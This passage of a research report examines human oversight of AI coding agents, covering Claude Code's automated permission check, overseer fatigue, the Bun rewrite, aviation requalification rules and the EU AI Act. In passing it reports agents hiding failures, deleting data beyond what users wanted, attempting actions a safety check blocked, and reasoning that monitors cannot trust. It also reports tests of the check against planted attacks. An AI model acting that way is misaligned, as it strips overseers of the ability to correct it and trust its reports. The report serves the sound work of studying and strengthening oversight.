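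Anthropic interprets this to mean that newcomers approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support this, since 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

However, the interruption rate is per turn, and a longer turn gives a person more chances to interrupt. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. Expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but if experienced users also give the agent longer turns, they could interrupt more turns without watching more closely. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, because those who had bad experiences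 may have stopped using the product.

A more worrying result comes from agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical. Faults in these tasks are probably also the hardest to notice later. The figures rely on Claude's classification of the records, and Anthropic can't see any checks that customers make outside those records.

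### What Anthropic's engineers said

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. The company describes a "paradox of supervision" in which using Claude well means supervising it, but supervising it takes the same coding skills that may fade if people rely on it too much. One engineer worried less about losing those skills than about no longer being able to use AI safely.

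Another engineer used to explore every setting in a new tool to learn what it could do, but now asked AI how to use it and "so I lack the expertise". This is failed skill formation, and it can happen again with each new tool. A colleague similarly said that tracking down a hard fault used to mean reading a lot of irrelevant code and documentation, which taught people how the system worked. Now Claude often takes them straight to the problem without that reading.

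Some colleagues disagreed. One said they learned faster because they could test ideas faster with AI. Another admitted to losing skills but expected to recover them if necessary. A third rejected the idea of getting "rusty" because it implies that programming will one day go back to how it was. This is a good reason not to mourn the skill of writing code by hand, but someone still needs to be able to check what the agent wrote.

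Several people also asked their colleagues fewer questions. One sent 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer regretted that junior staff came by less often, but acknowledged that they got better answers and learned faster. If colleagues explain less to each other, fewer people may know why a permission rule exists when its author leaves.

The respondents worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and did not answer anonymously, so the company warns that they may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. Employees in that position had little reason to invent worries about supervision, although people with strong opinions either way may have been more likely to reply. The engineers were describing how they felt about their skills, and nobody tested whether they had become worse at finding faults.

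### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Bainbridge's irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less she knows about what is going on, so she is least prepared to take over when the machine fails.

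Claude Code's auto mode has a handover of this kind. According to Anthropic, if the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the product goes back to asking the user for approval. A user who may not have read a command for hours then has to judge an agent that has repeatedly attempted actions the check blocked as unsafe.

Mitchell and colleagues argue as follows:

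1. Good oversight takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work.
2. Long use of AI weakens all three.
3. Overseers therefore get worse at their job by doing it.
4. Developers treat people's approval as a sign of success, so training may favour output that a tired person will readily approve, which weakens oversight further.

Decades of research on automation support the first step. The paper supports the second with work on deskilling, reduced critical thinking and excessive trust in AI, and with early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The Trio experiment and the colonoscopy study are further evidence, with the weaknesses described earlier. But much of this research concerns people who use AI for their own work, which is different from overseeing an agent. An overseer who spends her day investigating an agent's mistakes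 may get more practice in diagnosis than before.

The third step is an inference, because the paper includes no study that tested the same overseers' ability to find faults before and after months of supervising agents. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test comes closest, but it happened within a session, and a night's sleep might reverse it.

The paper also draws on the interviews with 17 developers for its account of how overseers take shortcuts. Passi co-wrote both papers, so their findings shouldn't count as independent.

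Mitchell and colleagues call the fourth step a "potential" loop. They have evidence for parts of it, namely that users tend to prefer models that flatter them and that agents sometimes hide their failures. No one has tested whether training on approvals from tired people makes the next model harder to oversee.

They answer three alternative views. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must follow and authorise as it works, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. The two tasks do differ, but the point about speed is a version of the claim about churn and, like that claim, lacks evidence on how long people take to adjust. Experienced users' higher interruption rate may mean that some are already adapting.

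Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the view that better tools and clearer explanations will solve the problem. But they point out that explanations can be wrong, that people need judgement to evaluate them, and that no interface can fix a schedule that leaves someone approving actions all day.

The third view is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making models behave as intended. The paper answers that nobody has shown this yet, that regulations and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that training based on people's ratings will reproduce whatever the raters miss. This is a good answer for today's agents, but it doesn't settle how much oversight people will need once training depends less on human ratings, a shift the paper notes is already under way.

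One remedy they propose is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. Doing this regularly could also provide the missing evidence for their third step, because a firm would see whether the same people caught fewer errors over time. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

### Four explanations for a missed fault

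Gaube and colleagues write that finding an AI system's errors depends on whether people can detect them, whether the overseer has the ability to do so, and whether she has an effective way to intervene. Outdated knowledge reduces her ability. An opaque model makes the fault harder for anyone to detect. Inattention and volume can defeat an overseer who would have recognised the fault if she had looked at it properly. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

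| Main cause | When overseers would miss more faults |
|---|---|
| Outdated tool knowledge | Just after a tool changes, until they relearn it |
| Inattention | Late in a session or shift, until they rest |
| Volume | Whenever each overseer has more to check |
| Opacity of the model | Even when an expert has plenty of time |

Inattention best fits the results of Anthropic's test, because the testers' knowledge can't have gone out of date between the tenth prompt and the sixtieth. But even early on they approved five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the only cause. Some may never have read the prompts closely, and others may not have understood the commands. Asking them afterwards to pick out the dangerous command from a list would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

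There is less direct evidence about outdated knowledge. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and compared how often people achieved their goal, with evidence such as passing tests. Novices at a task succeeded in 15% of sessions, while people with at least intermediate expertise succeeded in 28% to 33%. Having a job in software made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. When a session ran into trouble, experts succeeded in 15% of cases and novices in 4%.

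This suggests that understanding the problem matters more than a background in coding, which would mean that durable knowledge stays useful as tools change. But people can finish a task without noticing everything that went wrong in it. Claude also rated people's expertise partly by what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, so the measure includes some of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The measure also mixes the two kinds of knowledge, since a senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust programming language counts as a beginner, however much they know about software in general.

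Outdated knowledge was not involved in the deletion of PocketOS's database or of the 48,000 files. It could still be a cause elsewhere, because an incident report may not record which version of a tool the reviewer had learned. A firm could look for the pattern in the table by planting similar faults before and after a major release. If reviewers missed more faults straight after the release and then recovered, the change would be hard to explain by fatigue.

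As for opacity, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models' displayed reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Overseers can't fix this by learning more. The change may have made little difference to the developers interviewed, most of whom never made a point of reading their agents' reasoning, but it matters a lot to anyone investigating an incident.

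The causes can also make each other worse. Suppose an overseer has an hour a day to check 40 actions, or 90 seconds for each. Then a tool changes, and for ten of the actions she has to spend three minutes each looking up what a setting means. That takes half her hour and leaves 45 seconds to check each action. If she then misses a fault in an action she understands, the mistake will look like haste, even though the change to the tool caused it.

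### Half a million lines in eleven days

The rewriting of Bun is an extreme example of the problem of volume. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. Its creator, Sumner, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he had Claude translate it from Zig, its original language, into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the rewrite took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the first full draft in about two days. It didn't compile, and they took about 12 hours to fix some 1,600 compiler errors.

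One person could not have read all this with any care. He would have had to read 34 lines a minute, without sleeping, to finish 535,496 lines in 11 days. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, the reading would take about 1,340 hours, or three quarters of an 1,800-hour working year. Even at 1,000 lines an hour, it would take more than 13 forty-hour weeks. Including all of the more than one million lines that the proposed change added would roughly double these figures.

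Sumner supervised the process instead. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern, then read the resulting guide himself. He tried the method on three files before starting on the other 1,445. Two more copies of Claude reviewed every line. They saw only the changes and were told to assume the changes were wrong. While the agents worked, he read samples of their output, and when he found a problem he changed their instructions rather than correcting the code by hand.

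Sumner's own knowledge mattered early on. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began setting aside or discarding each other's unfinished work with commands from Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Sumner recognised what was happening and banned the commands. Git is much older than coding agents, so he was applying durable knowledge to a new situation.

He relied heavily on Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks, to check that the result worked. The interviewed developers took the same shortcut, but his form of it was stronger because the tests already existed and, being written in TypeScript, worked for both versions. A developer who asks an agent to write both the code and the tests has much weaker evidence, since the same misunderstanding can affect both.

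Even a million checks miss some faults. Sumner rewrote Bun because it kept having memory faults, such as using memory after releasing it, and the old version had presumably passed its tests with many of those faults in it. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, whether or not anyone reads the code. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner's report that Claude Code switched to the new version in June and "barely anyone noticed". That is encouraging, but users may not notice a rare memory fault for a long time.

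The rewrite was also churn for the people who maintain Bun, because the Zig code they knew became Rust in less than two weeks. Sumner kept the new version's structure close to the original, partly so that his team could still maintain it, which kept their knowledge of how Bun works useful. He had worked on Bun for five years and had an unusually thorough set of tests. A firm that lets agents rewrite its software without such experience or tests would have far less to rely on when checking the same amount of work.

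### Help from another AI

If agents produce more than people can read, overseers could use AI to do some of the reading, and many already do. In Anthropic's survey, 42% of respondents used Claude every day to understand existing code. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* had an agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change, to check that the main parts were connected properly. The same developer gave two agents identical prompts and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

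It isn't clear how much such help improves people's ability to find faults. Anthropic's test compared an automated check with people working alone, and did not include people who had the check's assistance. But Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The rest of this table follows from those figures and the totals:

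| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. If either the check or the tester could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only six, or about 5%, of those it missed. The 5% is uncertain because the count is so small, but testers added very little in the cases where the firm most needed a human reviewer.

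A person might do better if the check referred only doubtful cases to her, with its reasons, because she would have far fewer to read and could spend longer on each. But she might also simply accept its conclusions. The error-finding interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. An overseer who feels surer without being right more often may be worse off, since she has less reason to look again.

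The main objection to relying on such help is that someone must be able to tell when it is wrong. Anthropic ran an earlier version of its check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and the check missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

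A user is well placed to catch these mistakes because she knows what she meant. That knowledge doesn't go out of date when a tool changes, though she still has to understand what the command would do. Anthropic said that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it gave similar advice when it made auto mode the default.

Overseers can find out how good a helper is by testing it on faults they already know about, without understanding every decision it makes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones Anthropic's check would miss. Anthropic reports that after it strengthened the check, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A small group of specialists can do this testing for thousands of users, who then don't all need the same up-to-date knowledge.

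But a test covers only the faults its designers thought of. If none had thought of folder junctions, the test could have passed and still allowed the September deletion. Someone also has to update the test as tools change, which takes the current, tool-specific knowledge that the helper was supposed to make less necessary. Fewer people would need that knowledge, but the consequences would be worse if they fell behind, because everyone who relied on the test would be exposed to the same gap.

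Users also have to learn the helper's own settings. Auto mode suspends any permission rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, but the rule takes effect again when the user leaves auto mode. Someone who wrote such a rule months ago and has worked in auto mode ever since could switch modes expecting to approve each command, only for the agent to run whatever the old rule allows without asking.

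## How other professions keep skills current, and what the law asks of AI overseers

An overseer can approve an AI agent's next command after months without reading a log, and usually nobody checks whether she still knows how to read one. An airline pilot who hadn't flown for that long would have to requalify before flying again. Pilots and nuclear reactor operators need some skills they hope never to use, so regulators set how often they must practise and prove them. European law will soon require competent overseers for some AI systems, but it doesn't set how often they must practise or prove their skills.

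### Rules for pilots and reactor operators

In the United States, the rules bind the airline as well as the pilot. The federal regulation *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* (eCFR) bars airlines from using pilots who have not made at least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, either in the type of aircraft they will fly or in an approved simulator. Pilots who miss the deadline must make three more under the supervision of an examining check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and an instrument landing at the lowest limits the airline is allowed to use. The check pilot can require further manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is fit to fly.

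Captains also need a proficiency check every 12 months in the type of aircraft they fly, according to LegalFix's copy of the rule, *§ 121.441*. Every six months they need either another check or an approved simulator course. The eCFR's *Subpart N* requires at least four hours at the controls in such a course, with a briefing before and after. In Flying's *Salt Lake CQ, and Skiing Too*, one captain describes spending two days in the simulator every six months.

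These intervals mainly protect against skill atrophy. Aviation deals with obsolescence separately, through training when equipment changes. Pilots who move to another aircraft take transition training. If a variant of their own aircraft differs enough, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can require "differences training" before they fly it. Airlines must keep a written curriculum for each type up to date and get the FAA's approval when they revise it. When a modification changes how an aircraft performs or functions, the simulator's operator must modify the simulator too. Pilots moving to a new type don't have to repeat subjects they have already passed if those subjects apply to both aircraft, so the new training can concentrate on the differences.

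Reactor operators face a similar mixture of requirements. Part 55 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations requires them to follow a continuous requalification programme that runs in cycles of up to two years, with a written examination each cycle and an operating test every year. The programme must also keep them informed of changes to the plant's design and procedures. To keep an active licence, they must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty.

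### Whether requalification preserves skill

The effect of these rules is hard to measure. Airlines are very safe, but they also have reliable aircraft, air traffic control and decades of accident investigation, and there is no comparison group of airline pilots exempt from the rules.

In the simulator experiment, the sixteen pilots had less trouble flying by hand than keeping track of their position without a map display. This suggests that a rule may protect only the skills it covers, as three landings a quarter give pilots no practice at tracking their position. An equivalent rule for overseers might require them to open the log viewer three times a quarter, which would keep them quick at finding the logs but do little for their ability to diagnose a fault.

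Medicine offers a better comparison, because the board that certifies American internists gave lifelong certificates until 1990 and ten-year certificates after that. In two 2014 studies, researchers compared doctors certified before and after the change. Hayes and colleagues looked at 105 internists in veterans' hospitals and found no significant differences on ten measures of the quality of care. Gray and colleagues found that requiring recertification did not change how often patients were hospitalized for conditions that good outpatient care can often prevent, though it slightly slowed the growth in the cost of their care.

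These results are discouraging, but they don't show that testing is useless. Doctors with lifelong certificates may have kept learning anyway, and hospital admissions depend on much besides a doctor's knowledge. Recertification also relied heavily on a written exam, whereas pilots have to handle a failed engine in front of an examiner. For overseers, the results are a reason to prefer a test that requires finding a fault over a quiz about agents.

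US regulators have one way to notice when pilot training is failing. A trainee who progresses well can take the flight check before completing all the scheduled hours. If 20% of the trainees who take the check early at a training base fail it over a six-month period, the airline can't offer early checks there until the FAA finds that the training has improved. A firm could similarly let experienced engineers skip a course if they pass the test, and review the course when too many of them fail.

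### What makes the rules workable, and whether agents allow it

Aircraft change slowly, and a pilot usually flies one type for years. The FAA decides whether a new variant requires training, but nobody has that role for agent infrastructure, where the owner of any server can change its tools at any time. A yearly check also makes less sense for short-lived products. An engineer who qualified on OpenAI's Agent Builder the day it launched would have been due for one annual check before the product's scheduled closure.

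Overseers also have more to keep up with. Suppose that, under a rule like the one for pilots, an overseer had to investigate three incidents in each of her tools every 90 days, and each took an hour. That would take about 12 hours a year for one tool and about 122 hours for ten, or 7% of an 1,800-hour working year, for practice alone. The captain's four days in a simulator come to about 32 hours a year, not counting ground school and other checks. The upkeep example with 200 interfaces and a one-year half-life required 416 hours, thirteen times the captain's simulator time.

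Pilots can rehearse many dangerous situations because the industry already knows what they are. Windshear and engine failure don't change much from year to year. Some agent failures also recur, such as deleting files outside the intended folder or using a password found in an unrelated file, and a firm could build exercises from published incidents. But agents have been in wide use for only a few years, and a more capable model may fail in ways that no exercise covers yet. Gaube and colleagues list who is qualified to oversee AI as an open research question. They add that shorter gaps between developing a system and deploying it make it harder to identify the abilities overseers need.

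Simulation is easier with agents than with aircraft. A firm can copy its software into a sandbox, replay a past incident and have an overseer try to stop it. If the firm builds the copy from the version it runs, the exercise will stay current without much extra work. A flight simulator, by contrast, is an expensive machine that someone has to modify separately. Anthropic's test with dangerous prompts shows that firms can run an exercise in conditions close to ordinary work.

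Paid training time is probably the biggest gap. An airline has to provide training because it can't legally use a pilot who hasn't done it, and its competitors bear the same cost. A firm that gives its overseers 50 hours of practice a year can't be sure its competitors will bear that cost too, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the firm. A legal requirement could fix this even if it didn't improve the training.

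### What European law requires in December 2026

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with overseers' knowledge. They distinguish a system's provider, which develops it or sells it under its own name, from its deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, softened one of the articles and delayed the other two. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start.

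| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support staff's AI literacy | Applies, in a softer form since July |
| 14, human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Doesn't apply yet |
| 26, deployers' duties | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to competent, trained people | Doesn't apply yet |

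Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, and it didn't change the wording of either article.

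Article 4 previously required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Now they only have to support the development of that literacy and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Legislators argued that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular. Before the amendment, the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. The same warning applies to firms that consider overseers trained once they have been sent the release notes.

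The duties for high-risk systems will be more demanding. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires providers to enable overseers to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A 2025 legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that this duty will be hard to enforce, and that by focusing on providers the Act neglects causes of the bias that lie in design and context. A provider can warn overseers about overreliance, but the deployer decides how many commands they have to approve in an afternoon.

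The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also keep any of the system's logs they control for at least six months. New versions of MCP have come out about five months apart on average, so if a firm adopted each one promptly, six months of its logs would often span two versions, and an auditor would need to understand both.

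Many agents will fall outside these duties. A system's purpose can make it high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), which discusses the Commission's guidelines, gives the example of an agent used to sift CVs. Under the guidelines, human involvement "has no effect" on the classification, so a firm can't avoid the rules by having a person approve every decision. A coding agent that maintains a car rental firm's database would probably not be high-risk, even though it can do serious damage.

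The delay also leaves a gap for older systems. If a firm puts a high-risk agent into service before the rules start, the rules will apply to that agent only once its design changes significantly. The firm could therefore put off the duty to assign competent overseers by avoiding significant changes to the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

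### Retesting after a tool changes

None of the three articles requires a firm to retest its overseers when a tool changes or at fixed intervals. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or gives the system a new purpose (reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). This definition concerns only the system, so an update that moved the tool-call records wouldn't count if the system still complied, even if the overseer could no longer find them.

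Article 26 could still imply a duty to retrain. An overseer who can't interpret the new version's output arguably no longer has the "necessary competence", and her employer would be in breach if it kept her in the role. But without a set test or deadline, a regulator may discover that she lacks competence only after something has gone wrong, whereas the FAA can require training before a pilot flies.

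In *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) propose something closer to the aviation model. People who oversee high-risk systems would have a documented assessment of their competence, which the employer would review at least once a year or when the system changes. The authors advise against introducing a certificate yet, because they found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 requires. Most validated tests are for students and the general public. The brief also describes the duties for high-risk systems as remaining "in force", which could mislead readers because those duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

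The words "or when the system changes" are the important part of the proposal. Suppose an overseer's tool-specific knowledge has a one-year half-life and she catches up only when she has a scheduled review. The average share of it that is out of date would be:

| Time between reviews | Average share out of date |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 28% |
| 6 months | 15% |
| 90 days | 8% |

Even at the pilots' 90-day interval, some of her knowledge would be outdated most of the time. Retraining her before each change takes effect would avoid this, provided she hears about the change in advance.

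### Drills with planted faults

Firms can test their overseers without waiting for a law. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's work and giving overseers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. Anthropic's test showed that such a drill can reveal a problem, but it did not show whether regular drills make people more attentive.

Ten five-minute drills a month would take an overseer about ten hours a year, though someone must also write realistic faults and make sure they can't do any harm. In the short run, the results give only a rough estimate of one person's skill. If she catches eight faults out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Combining the results of 20 people would estimate the team's average catch rate to within about six percentage points, which is accurate enough to show whether performance drops after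 a major release. Judging the team rather than individuals would also reduce the risk that managers use a few unlucky misses against someone.

The main drawback is that people adapt to the test. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Overseers who know their score counts may learn to recognise the style of the planted faults. They may also refuse anything unusual, which would raise their score but slow everyone else down. A firm should therefore count false alarms as well as misses, and base new planted faults on recent incidents.

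### Practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that overseers regularly do some of their work without an assistant. The learning experiments indirectly support this. The hour a week suggested earlier would take just under 3% of an overseer's working year.

An overseer's practice should resemble the judgement she has to make. Writing code by hand would help her understand code but might teach her nothing about tracing an agent's actions through three systems. Reconstructing a past incident would be better practice, especially if she also had to say how she would have stopped it. Some exercises will stop making sense as the tools change, so someone has to replace them.

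Mitchell and colleagues also describe building practice into ordinary work by having the person record a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. A firm could then compare her decision with the automated check's result. Recording a decision first would be far too slow for every permission prompt, but it could work for the few that involve deleting data or changing access rights. People may not welcome it, since early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

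### Rotation

Anthropic's testers did worse later in their sessions, which tentatively supports giving people breaks and moving them between tasks. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and sharing long-running jobs between shifts. Each handover takes time, and the person taking over may miss something their predecessor noticed.

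Rotation can also work against specialisation. The four inspectors in the earlier example each cover 50 interfaces. If they rotated through all 200, their total upkeep would quadruple. Rotating them between approving actions, investigating incidents and writing drills, all for the same tools, would add variety without giving them more to relearn.

Some overlap is still worth the extra time. If two people learned each interface, upkeep would only double, to 832 hours a year, and the firm would no longer lose all knowledge of 50 interfaces when one person resigned.

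### Retraining before a breaking change

The closest equivalent to differences training would be a rule that a firm can't adopt a breaking change to a tool until the people who inspect that tool have learned the change and passed a short test. This would address obsolescence more directly than the other measures, although no trial seems to have compared it with yearly training.

One person could do most of the preparation. Suppose a change takes three hours to understand and 20 overseers need to know about it. Studying it separately would take them 60 hours in total. If one engineer took three hours to work out how the change affects inspection, then wrote a 20-minute exercise for the other 19, the total would be a little over nine hours, plus the time to write the exercise. The exercise might ask them to use logs in the new format to find which application deleted a file. But if the engineer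 misunderstood the change, all 20 would learn the same mistake.

Knowing when to retrain is harder. A server's owner may change a tool without announcing it in release notes. A firm could have a program compare each server's tool definitions with the previous day's and hold back any that had changed until someone reviewed them. The program would miss a tool whose behavior changed but whose description did not. It would also flag many rewordings, because rewritten descriptions were among the most common changes in MCP servers. Reviewers might start dismissing these alerts as readily as they approve permission prompts.

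### Freezing versions

For its riskiest agents, a firm could temporarily freeze the versions of the framework, the servers and their tools. The overseers' knowledge would then stay current, and they would have time to learn how the system tends to fail. The case for this rests on reasoning rather than trials, and the overseers could still lose skill through lack of practice.

The main danger of keeping an old version is missing security fixes. Publishing a fix can show attackers where the weakness is, so an old version may become more dangerous the longer a firm keeps it. The best compromise is to accept security fixes quickly and delay everything else, but this works only if the supplier releases security fixes separately. If the only fix comes in a new version that also moves the logs, the firm has to choose between keeping a known flaw and accepting weaker inspection while its overseers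 learn the new version. It could limit the harm by reducing the agent's permissions until they have learned it.

A freeze also postpones relearning, so the firm needs to use the time for study. MCP's policy now gives a year's notice for deprecated features. With that much notice, an overseer could complete the 180 hours of study in the earlier example at about three and a half hours a week, practising on a copy of the new version while the old one stayed in use.

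Freezing works best for software that the firm runs itself, because a supplier can close a hosted service or change the model behind an agent while everything around it stays the same. A firm that wants to freeze a high-risk agent therefore has to check, before choosing its tools, which ones it could keep running without the supplier's help.
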